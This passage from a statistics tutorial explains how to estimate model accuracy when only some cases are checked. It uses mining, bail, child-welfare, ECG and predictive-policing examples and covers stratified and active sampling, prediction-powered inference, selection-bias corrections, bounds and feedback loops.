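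Their alternative gives every question in a group the same weight. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the researchers measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. They put questions with no variation in one stratum and divide the rest into four more by the amount of variation. They then divide the labels among the strata by an approximate version of Neyman's rule, estimating the spread of each stratum from how often the smaller model's answers agree, and draw questions at random within each stratum.

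With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) by up to 28 percent compared with uniform sampling. On MMLU-Redux, a test of academic knowledge, 144 labels were as informative as 200 random ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 were as informative as 30. The savings are useful but modest, since a 28 percent cut in squared error makes the typical error only about 15 percent smaller. The benchmarks also had answers that software could mark automatically, and Liu and colleagues caution that open-ended tasks remain difficult.

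### Starting from a guess for every case

So far the surrogate has only helped to decide which cases to check. Its guesses can also enter the estimate itself without causing bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages a guess over all cases and then corrects that average using the checked ones. Active statistical inference, introduced by Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès in 2024, adds unequal selection probabilities. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give the formula, which in this notation is

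estimated mean = (1/N) × sum of [g + (R/π) × (y − g)]

Here y is the true outcome and g is the guess. The quantity can be any average, such as the share of blocks with ore or a model's accuracy. For accuracy, y is 1 if the model was right about a case, and g is a guess at whether it was, for example from an automatic judge.

The guesses can't bias the estimate, provided they do not depend on the lottery. R/π averages 1, so each case contributes g + (y − g) on average, which is just y. A bad guess adds an error to the first term, and the correction removes it. What the guesses do affect is the precision. If each case has its own independent draw, the variance of the estimate for a fixed population is

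variance = (1/N²) × sum of [(y − g)² × (1/π − 1)]

Better guesses make y − g smaller, which reduces the variance and narrows the interval.

In the drilling example, suppose that before drilling starts, geologists mark 1,000 of the 9,500 unflagged blocks as promising. They guess that 500 of these hold ore, as do 200 of the other 8,500, for a total of 700. If the guesses are right, using them with the 190 random holes reduces the 95 percent margin of error on the number of missed ore blocks from about 350 to about 290.

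The improvement comes from correcting unlucky draws. The 190 holes would include 20 promising blocks on average, but a lottery might pick 26. If 13 of those and 4 of the other 164 hold ore, simple weighting gives 17 × 50, or 850 missed ore blocks. The geologists' guesses for the same 190 blocks add up to 16.9, so the holes contain only 0.1 more ore blocks than the map predicted. Adding 0.1 × 50 to the map's predicted total of 700 gives a corrected estimate of about 705.

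If the geologists had marked the wrong 1,000 blocks, with no more ore than anywhere else, the estimate would still average 700, but the margin would grow to about 400, which is worse than with no map. Analysts can limit this increase by multiplying the guesses by a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring the guesses. They can estimate the coefficient from the checked cases, although this adds some error when there are few checks.

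Active inference then sets the selection probabilities. The best probability for each case is proportional to the typical size of y − g among cases of that kind, so the company would drill more holes where the map's errors are likely to be large. That size is again unknown, and a bad guess about it can do more harm than a bad guess about the ore.

### When the probabilities get too small

Suppose the company gives each of 1,000 blocks it considers hopeless a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection, but 50 of them hold ore. About 95 percent of the time, the lottery picks none of those 50, and the estimate of the missed ore among these blocks is zero. In nearly all the other lotteries it picks one, and the estimate is 1,000, which roughly doubles the apparent amount of ore on the property. The estimates correctly average 50 over all lotteries, but no single lottery gives an estimate close to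 50.

The intervals can also be too narrow. When the lottery misses all 50 blocks, the data contain no sign that these blocks are a problem, so the usual standard error is too small.

Overconfident models create this situation by themselves, because they assign near-zero uncertainty to some cases that they get wrong. Li and colleagues show this with a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, which they used to estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging. A model predicted each person's answer, and active sampling favoured people whose predicted probability of approval was near one half. When the model was trained on little data, its uncertainty estimates were poor, and active sampling gave less precise results than surveying people uniformly at random. Its precision also varied much more from one draw to the next. The 90 percent intervals still covered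 the true value at about the intended rate, so the poor uncertainty estimates reduced precision without introducing bias.

They found a similar weakness when GPT-4o labelled texts for political leaning, politeness and misinformation and stated its confidence in each label. Choosing texts for human review based on that confidence often gave wide intervals.

Robust sampling limits extreme weights by mixing the model's suggested selection probabilities with uniform ones. Suppose the uniform probability is 2 percent and an overconfident model assigns some case 0.02 percent, which gives it a weight of 5,000. A plain average of the two probabilities is about 1 percent, which reduces the weight to 99. A geometric average is 0.2 percent, which gives a weight of 500 before the analyst rescales the probabilities to fit the budget. The geometric mix worked best on the survey data, even though it protects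 less against extreme weights. The analyst chooses the degree of mixing by estimating which one gives the smallest variance, and allows for errors in that estimate by planning for a bad case within set limits.

With these safeguards, robust sampling was essentially never worse than either uniform or ordinary active sampling in the experiments, and sometimes much better than both. But the guarantee holds only for large samples and depends on estimating the errors well enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the limits the analyst sets for the bad case.

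Uniform sampling may be hard to beat even without extreme probabilities. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the public code for active inference on the same Pew survey. The code processes people one at a time and normally selects them using an equal mix of active and uniform probabilities. Fully uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than this mix. On two other real datasets and a simulated one, uniform sampling was about as good and often better. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to one survey, although the Pew comparison averaged only ten runs.

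### Checking in waves and stopping early

Companies rarely drill all their holes at once, and they want to use early results to place later ones. The weights can allow for this, but they must reflect that a block is available in the second wave only if it wasn't selected in the first. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) gives weights for any number of waves. Suppose a block has a 2 percent chance of selection in the first wave. If it isn't selected, the company uses the first-wave results to give it a 10 percent chance in the second. If the company selects the block in the first wave, its weight for that wave is 1/0.02, or 50. If the company selects it only in the second, its weight for that wave is 1/(0.98 × 0.10), or about 10.

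The analyst computes an estimate from each wave and averages the estimates using weights fixed in advance, for example in proportion to each wave's planned size. Kluger and Bates prove that the resulting intervals are valid in large samples. Their method requires every selection probability to be bounded away from both 0 and 1. If the first wave is certain to select a block, later waves can never select it, so they provide no information about blocks like it.

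Fixing the shares in advance matters because pooling all the results can cause bias. Suppose a group of answers is 90 percent correct. An evaluator checks two of them, and checks eight more only if one is correct and the other is wrong. With probability 0.81 both are correct, and the evaluator reports 100 percent. With probability 0.18 only one is correct, and the evaluator pools all ten answers and reports 82 percent on average. With probability 0.01 both are wrong, and the evaluator reports zero. The expected report is about 96 percent, because the evaluator stops checking when the first two answers are correct, so no later errors can lower the result.

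Stopping when the result looks good causes a similar problem. Suppose the company checks its estimate after 95 of its 190 random holes and stops drilling if the estimated sensitivity is at least 40 percent. Each hole then counts for 100 blocks, so the company would stop if no more than 4 holes had hit ore. This happens about 16 percent of the time, and the company then reports a sensitivity of 43 percent or more, although the true value is 30 percent. If it drilled the other 95 holes instead of stopping, the new results would usually lower the estimate.

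Ordinary intervals also become unreliable when an analyst recalculates them as results come in. With 95 percent intervals calculated at five evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 14 percent, not 5. The simplest protection is to fix the number of checks before the first one. An analyst who may need to stop early can use wider intervals designed to hold at every point simultaneously. Sfyraki and Wang prove a bound of this type for active inference, but it helps little early on. A tenth of the way through the planned run, it still allows an error of 90 percent of the quantity being estimated, because their running total starts at zero and reaches the right level only as the last cases come in.

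### How much the extra steps add

Most of these studies compare a new method with uniform sampling. That can exaggerate the benefit of the method's more complicated parts, because much simpler uses of the same scores also beat uniform sampling. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) separates the benefit of the complicated parts from that of simply using the scores. It used three datasets of human preferences between AI responses, and judgements of whether the answers of 19 question-answering systems were supported by the evidence they cited. People had already labelled every case, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only the ones each method selected, and compare the resulting estimate with the true value.

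Their reference method sorts the cases into ten bins by automatic score, samples from each bin in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels. Sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7 to 62 percent higher on the preference data, and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems.

Correcting the estimate with the scores, as in prediction-powered inference, added very little when the evaluator already had fine bins, because bins and corrections mostly use the same information. Even the best possible linear correction, which requires knowing all the labels, reduced the mean squared error by only 1 to 5 percent. Without bins, the same kind of correction reduced it by up to 38 percent on the preference data.

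Giving the bins unequal numbers of labels had larger effects in both directions. The researchers used the scores to predict how much the human labels would vary in each bin, and assigned more labels where they expected more variation. Mean squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top bin were almost all close to 1, so the rule cut that bin's share from 25 labels to 5. But people judged 23 percent of the answers in that bin to be unsupported, so the scores were overconfident and the rule assigned too few labels there.

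With 250 labels per system, a version of robust sampling adapted to these data beat its own uniform-sampling control for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple binned average for only 4. Li and colleagues compared their robust method with uniform and ordinary active sampling, so this result does not contradict theirs. It suggests that evaluators should try the binned average first and use a more complicated method only if it does better.

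More precise estimates for individual systems do not guarantee a better choice between them. The unequal allocation improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, but it led to the best system in 97.2 percent of trials, compared with 99.1 percent for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, it led to the wrong system in 14.2 percent of trials, compared with 10.1 percent for proportional sampling. A ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems, so a large error for one strong system can matter more than small improvements for a dozen others. Evaluators with a fully labelled dataset from an earlier round can replay each sampling plan on it and count how often the plan leads to the best system.

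## Correcting the estimate when nobody drew lots

Most sets of checked cases were not chosen by lottery. For example, doctors sent the patients who worried them for biopsy, or a drilling manager chose sites over several seasons, and nobody recorded the probability of selecting each case. An analyst can still correct the results if the choice of cases depended only on recorded information, such as the model's prediction or a patient's age. If it also depended on something unrecorded, the correction can be badly wrong, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the data.

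### The Begg–Greenes correction

The correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 needs three numbers. Let F be the share of all cases that the model flagged, a the share of checked flagged cases that turned out positive, and b the same share for checked unflagged cases. Then

sensitivity = F × a / [F × a + (1 − F) × b]

specificity = (1 − F) × (1 − b) / [(1 − F) × (1 − b) + F × (1 − a)]

In the first formula, F × a estimates the share of all cases that are positive and flagged, and (1 − F) × b estimates the share that are positive but not flagged. On the company's second property, F is 0.05, a is 0.60 and b is 14/190, or 0.074. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 0.03/(0.03 + 0.07), or 30 percent, which matches the true value.

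This estimate matches the one from weighting with known probabilities, but the analyst did not use the 2 percent drilling rate. Instead, the analyst assumed that among cases with the same prediction, the unchecked ones are positive as often as the checked ones. Statisticians call outcomes that meet such a condition "missing at random", even if nobody chose at random which cases to check.

The assumption is often more believable within smaller groups. Suppose a public map shows a fault running through the property, and the company preferred to drill unflagged blocks near it.

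| Unflagged blocks | Total | Drilled | Drilled with ore | Estimated ore blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the fault | 1,500 | 110 | 22 | 300 |
| Elsewhere | 8,000 | 80 | 4 | 400 |

An analyst who ignores the fault sees ore in 26 of 190 holes and estimates 1,300 missed ore blocks and a sensitivity of 19 percent. Applying the correction separately to the two groups gives 700 missed ore blocks and a sensitivity of 30 percent. The company's preference does not bias this corrected estimate because the map records what that preference was based on.

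### Weights, imputation and doubly robust estimates

Two groups are easy to handle, but a hospital might record fifty facts about each patient, and most combinations of those facts would contain no checked cases. Analysts then replace the groups with a statistical model that predicts either whether a case gets checked or what its outcome is.

The analyst models the checking by estimating each case's selection probability from its recorded features, often with logistic regression, and weighting each checked case by the inverse of that probability. In the example, the estimated probabilities are 110/1,500 near the fault and 80/8,000 elsewhere, so each hole near the fault counts for about 13.6 blocks and each hole elsewhere counts for 100. This again gives an estimate of 700 missed ore blocks.

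To model the outcome, the analyst uses the checked blocks to predict the chance of ore in each unchecked one. This is called imputation. Rates of 20 percent near the fault and 5 percent elsewhere also give an estimate of 700.

Doubly robust estimators use both the outcome model and the selection model. They follow the formula for active inference, which starts with a guess for every case and corrects the total using the weighted errors in the checked cases. Here, though, the analyst has to estimate both the guesses and the selection probabilities. In large samples the result is right if either model is right. Suppose the analyst overlooks the fault when modelling the outcome and guesses 13.7 percent for every unflagged block, a total of 1,300. The holes near the fault contain about 7 more ore blocks than this guess implies, and the others about 7 fewer. With the correct weights of 13.6 near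 the fault and 100 elsewhere, the adjustment is 7 × 13.6 − 7 × 100, or about −600, which brings the total back to 700.

The reverse mistake is also harmless. If the guesses are 20 and 5 percent but the analyst gives every hole the same weight of 50, the guesses match the holes in both groups, leaving no error for the wrong weights to multiply. If the analyst overlooks the fault in both models, the estimate stays at 1,300. A "doubly robust" method therefore gives the analyst two chances to use the recorded information properly, but it does not correct for information that nobody recorded.

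### When the geologists knew something

Now suppose geologists walked the property and drilled unflagged blocks only where they saw signs of ore, without keeping notes. They drilled 190 such blocks, as before, but found ore in 57 of them instead of 14. The correction then takes b to be 30 percent, estimates 2,850 missed ore blocks, and gives a sensitivity of 9.5 percent, although the true sensitivity is still 30 percent.

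The naive estimate from these holes is 300 out of 357, or 84 percent, which is far too high. The corrected estimate is far too low, and its 95 percent interval of about 8 to 12 percent excludes the true value. Drilling more blocks chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

Nobody can detect the error from the data. If 30 percent of the unflagged blocks on another property held ore and a company drilled 190 of them at random, it would expect the same 57 hits, and the estimate of 9.5 percent would be correct. The two properties would differ only in the blocks nobody drilled.

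Showing that the recorded features predict the checking well doesn't rule out unrecorded influences either. The geologists might visit blocks near roads, so that a model of their choices fits closely, and still decide between two roadside blocks by looking at the rock. The best evidence comes from asking the people who chose the blocks what they looked at, and then finding out whether anyone wrote it down.

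### Worst-case bounds

If the company drilled no unflagged blocks, b has no value and the correction is impossible. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such gaps are normal when people make the decisions, because some cases are so clear to them that they always decide the same way. Their example is New Hampshire, where a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Weighting cannot show how such defendants would behave if released.

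The data still limit sensitivity and accuracy to a range. The company drilled all 500 flagged blocks and found ore in 300. The number of ore blocks it missed, M, could be anything from 0 to 9,500, so sensitivity, which is 300/(300 + M), lies between 3.1 and 100 percent. Accuracy lies between 3 and 98 percent. These are worst-case bounds, and no statistical method can tighten them without more data or more assumptions.

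The geologists' 190 holes add little. They show that the model missed at least 57 ore blocks, which lowers the upper bound on sensitivity to 84 percent, but the other 9,310 unflagged blocks could all hold ore or all be barren. The upper bound equals the naive estimate because every flagged block was drilled, so the naive calculation amounts to assuming that no undrilled block holds ore.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range.

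| What the analyst is willing to assume | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1% to 84% |
| Undrilled unflagged blocks hold ore no more often than the 190 drilled ones | 9.5% to 84% |
| Between 5% and 20% of the whole property holds ore | 15% to 60% |

The second row assumes only that the geologists were no worse than chance at picking blocks. Under that assumption, the misleading Begg–Greenes figure of 9.5 percent becomes a valid lower limit. The assumption in the third row could come from a regional survey, and it helps more because it sets both a lower and an upper limit on the missed ore. Each assumption is true of this property, so each range contains the true 30 percent. A false assumption would also have produced a narrow range, quite possibly one that excluded the true value.

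### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds treat every possibility alike, including the absurd one that all 9,310 undrilled blocks hold ore. A sensitivity analysis instead varies the doubtful assumption by degrees and reports the answer at each. (The name has nothing to do with a model's sensitivity, although here the analysis happens to be about that.)

The assumption that undrilled unflagged blocks are as rich as drilled ones is doubtful. Let r be the ore rate in the undrilled blocks divided by the 30 percent rate in the drilled ones. The number of missed ore blocks is then 57 + 9,310 × 0.30 × r.

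| Ratio r | Missed ore blocks | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,643 | 5% |
| 1 (the Begg–Greenes assumption) | 2,850 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 1,454 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 755 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 336 | 47% |
| 0 | 57 | 84% |

The true ratio is about 0.23. The company can't know this, but it can ask its geologists whether the blocks they picked were likely to be twice or ten times as rich as the rest, which they may be able to answer.

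The company can claim that its model finds at least half the ore only if the model missed no more than 300 ore blocks, which requires r to be below about 0.09. The geologists' picks would then have to be more than eleven times as rich as the blocks they passed over. A reader who finds that hard to believe should reject the claim.

A small random sample is usually more useful than arguing at length about r. If the company picked 50 of the undrilled unflagged blocks at random and found ore in 3, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's sensitivity would run from about 16 to 63 percent, with no assumption about the geologists. That range is still wide, but those 50 holes would have narrowed it more than the 190 the geologists chose.

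### Contraction

Sometimes the people who decide what to check differ in their decisions, and cases reach them more or less at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers, such as judges deciding bail, without guessing any missing outcome.

1. Find judges who receive similar defendants but release different shares of them.
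2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. Everyone in this group has a known outcome.
3. Rank the group by the model's predicted risk.
4. Move the riskiest defendants from "released" to "jailed" until the release rate has fallen to that of a stricter judge.
5. Count the bad outcomes among those still released, and compare the result with the stricter judge's actual record for the same number of defendants.

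The model only ever jails people whom a judge released, so the analyst never needs to know how a jailed person would have behaved.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The bad outcome was failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges may legally consider when setting bail. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Jailing those extra people gave the second group 9.9 percent fewer missed court dates. If the model had chosen which extra defendants to jail, starting from the lenient judges' decisions, jailing the same number would have cut missed court dates by 20.1 percent. The model could also have matched the judges' 9.9 percent reduction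 by raising the share of defendants jailed by only 2.8 percentage points.

This was because stricter judges did not simply jail the next-riskiest people. All of the second group's extra jailings could have come from the 12 percent of defendants the model ranked riskiest, but only a third did. On average across the four stricter groups, following the model's ranking would have had the same effect with less than half as many extra people jailed.

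Contraction requires judges to receive comparable cases and to differ enough in leniency. In New York, cases seem to be comparable within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, because the judge is whoever happens to be working. The hardest condition to verify is that the lenient judges are not unusually good at using unrecorded information, such as demeanour, to spot people who would flee. If they were, the people they released would be unusually safe, and the model would get credit for the judges' skill.

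Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this. They trained a model only on people whom the most lenient judges released, then used it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges released. If the lenient judges had a special skill, these predictions would have been too low. Instead, the predictions matched the actual outcomes closely at every level of risk. This is good evidence for New York, but another court or hospital would need its own test.

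The method also covers only people whom lenient judges release. It shows whether the model would choose better among them than the stricter judges do. It gives no information about the 17.1 percent whom even the lenient judges jailed, so it can't show whether the model would be right to free some of them or measure the model's accuracy over all defendants.

To estimate the effect of letting the model make every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to impute outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. Using these imputed outcomes, they estimated that the model could cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent with no extra jailing, or cut the number jailed by 42 percent with no more missed court dates. The imputation could be wrong if, for example, judges see gang tattoos that the data do not record and never release a young defendant who has one. It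 would then assign tattooed defendants the low risk of young defendants without tattoos.

Their sensitivity analysis makes the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges would jail is certain to miss court if released. The improvements then shrink to roughly 14 percent fewer missed court dates or 19 percent fewer people in jail. They don't disappear because most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those outcomes were on record. This robustness to missing data is much more persuasive than the model's AUC of 0.707 among released defendants, which is little evidence of whether the model could improve on the judges.

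### Estimating the missing rate from several deciders

Differences between the people who decide where to check can also yield an estimate for cases that nobody checked. Suppose the company assigns unflagged blocks at random to an eager geologist and a cautious one. Out of every 1,000 blocks, the cautious one drills 100 and finds ore in 35, while the eager one drills 300 and finds ore in 50. Their hit rates of 35 and 17 percent are both far above the true ore rate of 7.4 percent, because both can judge from the rock which blocks are more likely to hold ore. But the eager geologist drills 200 more blocks than the cautious one and finds only 15 more with ore, a rate of 7.5 percent, which is almost exactly the true rate.

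Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give the general formula and prove when it works. For a yes-or-no outcome, and among cases with the same recorded features,

share positive = Cov(R × y, Z) / Cov(R, Z)

Here y is the outcome, R is 1 if someone observed it, and Z identifies the decider. With two deciders, this is the difference in positives found divided by the difference in cases checked.

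Economists call the decider an instrumental variable, which affects whether people see an outcome but has no other connection with it. The deciders must check at different rates, and their assignment must be unrelated to anything unrecorded that affects the outcome. The decider must also not affect the outcome directly. Drilling meets this last condition, since who drills does not change how much ore is in the ground. Bail might not, if one judge's release conditions make people more likely to return to court.

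The formula also requires that the eager geologist's extra willingness to drill be unrelated to whether ore is present. In the example, her drilling rate is 20 percentage points higher than her colleague's for both ore blocks and barren blocks. If she had instead found 30 more ore blocks with her extra holes, because she was reading the rock as she went, the formula would have given 15 percent, twice the true figure. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of assumption too strong for most purposes.

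Without it, the analyst can return to bounds, which are tighter when there are several deciders. Chen and colleagues build on earlier bounds by the economist Charles Manski. In the simplest version, the eager geologist's results show that between 50 and 750 of every 1,000 unflagged blocks hold ore, since she left 700 undrilled. The cautious geologist's results give a range of 35 to 935. Both worked on random samples of the same ground, so, apart from chance variation, the true number must lie in both ranges, and the analyst can use the narrower one. That range puts the model's sensitivity between 4 and 39 percent. The upper limit would be useful to a sceptical buyer, but the lower one excludes almost nothing.

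Some researchers have used such differences to improve the predictions themselves. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the near-random assignment of New York's bail judges to correct for defendants whose conduct nobody observed. They report that the correction made the algorithms more accurate and also removed the discrimination it was meant to remove.

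### Asking experts about the missing outcomes

When deciders all decline to check a certain kind of case, their agreement may be informative. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using it in place of the missing outcomes. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which, unlike the outcome, is recorded for every case. Where the predicted chance of a check is below a small threshold, they treat the experts' implied verdict as the outcome. A mining company, for example, would count a block as barren if practically no geologist would drill one like it. Estimated selection probabilities can then correct for the uneven checking of the remaining cases.

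They tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only investigated cases have a recorded outcome, which here is whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. With a threshold of 5 percent, filling in the missing outcomes made no difference to overall performance, largely because the workers confidently rejected few cases.

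The correction made a large difference in a version of the data with partly invented decisions and outcomes, where the workers' confident rejections were correct by design. A model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the confidently rejected ones, and this became visible only when the test included them. Testing only on investigated cases can therefore hide a serious failure, but the experiment can't show that real experts' confident rejections deserve the same trust.

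The later *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) deals with records in which only one expert saw each case. It estimates how strongly each expert's past decisions influence the predicted decision, to distinguish a view that many experts share from the habit of one or two. It also warns that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and that the data alone can't show whether they do. If a test treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, a model's score will rise when it copies their errors and fall when it finds what they overlooked.

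Experts can also judge individual cases explicitly. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors may withdraw life support because they don't expect the patient to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. If researchers record all these deaths as failures to recover, a model trained on those records largely learns to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

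Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients. They could not observe the outcome of interest for 1,429 patients (57 percent), because treatment was withdrawn or limited or because of another fatal event, such as the failure of several organs. Three to five clinicians independently reviewed a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing from seven categories that ranged from no chance to more likely than not.

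For patients with a known outcome, Shen and colleagues report ordinary measures such as AUC and the Brier score. For the others, they report how closely the model agrees with the clinicians, and they are careful not to call this accuracy. Models with similar AUCs on the known outcomes could differ substantially in the probabilities they produced for the other patients. When the researchers adjusted their own model to agree better with the clinicians, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes.

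The separation is sensible because a combined score would be impossible to interpret. Suppose a model classified 90 percent of the patients with known outcomes correctly. Its accuracy over all 2,497 could be anywhere from 38 to 96 percent, and only opinion would narrow that range. The clinicians' opinions are informed, but clinicians who trained in hospitals where life support often ends early may have seen few of the late recoveries that would correct their pessimism. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, so when a model's prediction differs from an estimate, either could be wrong.

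### A target that tested patients cannot teach

Selective checking can also make a disease look predictable from data that contain no sign of it. In the study of ECGs by Schubert and colleagues, models trained on catheterized patients did worse than chance at ranking untested patients. Untested patients accounted for 65,854 emergency visits, compared with 2,437 visits that led to catheterization.

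The earlier example can show how a ranking reverses. Among patients with a normal ECG, a hidden form of disease affected 5 percent overall, but 39 percent of those tested and about 2 percent of those not tested. Suppose that a visible form also affects 2 percent of patients with a normal ECG and 25 percent of those with an abnormal one. Suppose too that doctors test most patients with an abnormal ECG whatever their symptoms, so the rate of the hidden form stays at 5 percent among those tested. No patient has both forms, and within each ECG group the visible form is equally common in tested and untested patients.

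| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Disease among tested patients | 41% | 30% |
| Disease among untested patients | 4% | 30% |

A model that learns the first row perfectly will rank the second row backwards. This happens whenever selection for testing raises hidden disease among normal-looking patients, relative to abnormal-looking ones, by more than the difference in visible disease between the two groups.

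Schubert and colleagues ran a simulation that varied how selectively patients were tested and how much of the disease was hidden from the ECG. With 70 percent of the disease hidden, they moved gradually from random testing to testing guided fully by symptoms and the ECG. The AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5 a little over halfway along and ended at 0.38. When they kept testing fully guided and varied the hidden share instead, the AUC fell below 0.5 once 35 to 40 percent of the disease was hidden. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease pushed the AUC below 0.5 without the other.

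They then tried to repair the model by weighting its training data. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUC unchanged at 0.378. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on the patients' symptoms, raised it to 0.638. An analyst with real hospital records could calculate only the first kind of weight unless the records included the symptoms that led to the test.

To see how the choice of target matters in real patients, Schubert and colleagues trained more models on patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had their coronary arteries examined. They then applied these models to the untested American patients and counted major cardiac events within 30 days. A model trained to detect a blocked artery, which often shows on an ECG, worked as intended, with events rising from 2.7 percent in the tenth of patients it scored lowest to 30.5 percent in the tenth it scored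 highest. For a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, events fell from 34.3 percent in the lowest tenth to 5.7 percent in the highest, and its AUC was 0.310. A model trained on all forms together had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than guessing, and the patients it scored lowest and those it scored highest were both at high risk.

The angina result may also have a simpler cause. All other patients in the Chongqing training data counted as negative examples, and nearly a quarter of them had had a heart attack. A model that learns to tell angina from heart attacks will give low scores to ECGs that show an attack, and patients with those ECGs have more cardiac events whether or not testing is selective. The reversal in the models trained on catheterized American patients is better evidence for the mechanism because their target was whether doctors reopened or bypassed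 an artery, so this objection does not apply to them.

In the simulation, a model trained only on the visible form of disease ranked patients as well as the ideally weighted model did; both had an AUC of 0.638. This approach doesn't require knowing why doctors ordered tests, but it does require diagnoses that separate one form from another. Because the model's probabilities leave out the hidden disease, they were less accurate for disease as a whole, with a Brier score of 0.214 compared with 0.183 for the ideally weighted model. A hospital could use such a model to decide whose ECG needs urgent attention, but not to tell a patient with chest pain and a normal ECG that nothing is wrong.

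## When the model learns from the cases it chose

The errors in the last section came from a single biased set of checked cases. Many systems repeat the process. A model picks cases, people check them, the outcomes are added to the training data, and the retrained model picks again. An early mistake then affects which data are collected later, so it can persist or grow, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove it.

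### Two districts with the same crime rate

Suppose a police department has one patrol and two districts, A and B. On any day, the patrol has a 50 percent chance of finding an incident, whichever district it visits. By chance, the records start with 6 incidents in A and 4 in B. Each morning the department picks a district to patrol at random, with each district's chance equal to its share of the recorded incidents. An incident enters the records only if the patrol finds it.

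The patrol initially goes to A 60 percent of the time, so about 60 percent of the new records come from A, and A's share of the records stays the same on average.

| New incidents recorded | Expected total in A | Expected total in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 66 | 44 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 606 | 404 | 202 |

The gap grows about a hundredfold even though the districts are identical. If the department instead sent the patrol every day to the district with more records, the last row would be 1,006 to 4.

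*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of coloured balls, in which drawing a colour can add another ball of that colour. When the true rates are equal, A's share of the records settles at a random value, which the new data then seem to confirm. The starting records alone determine the odds of each value. If A starts with 6 records and B with 4, A's share ends between 45 and 55 percent only about one time in five, and B ends up with more records than A about a quarter of the time.

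The department mistakenly treats the number of recorded incidents as the amount of crime. Dividing incidents by patrol days would reveal the problem, because both districts have one recorded incident for every two patrol days.

When the true rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find an incident on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second district's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent. But if both districts start with 10 records, the second would need nearly 800 years of daily patrols, ignoring chance, to have twice as many records as the first. The shift is faster when the rates differ more. In a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, California, where the busier one had 57 percent of the incidents, nearly all patrols were going there within 1,000 days.

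### Drug records in Oakland

The Oakland figures came from earlier work by Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*. They used a national health survey and a simulated population resembling Oakland's to estimate how many people used drugs in each part of the city. The estimated rate of use was fairly even. But police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. (The article calls the records arrests, but HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a follow-up to the article, explains that they were a version of the police department's crime reports.)

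Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large seller of predictive-policing software, on these records for every day of 2011. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

That disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra incidents to the next day's data. The algorithm's predictions became increasingly concentrated in the targeted areas. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can occur but doesn't measure its size in a real city.

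Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes PredPol's response that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good reason not to treat the Oakland figures as a measurement of PredPol's product, and it also supports the general warning about records that depend on where police choose to look.

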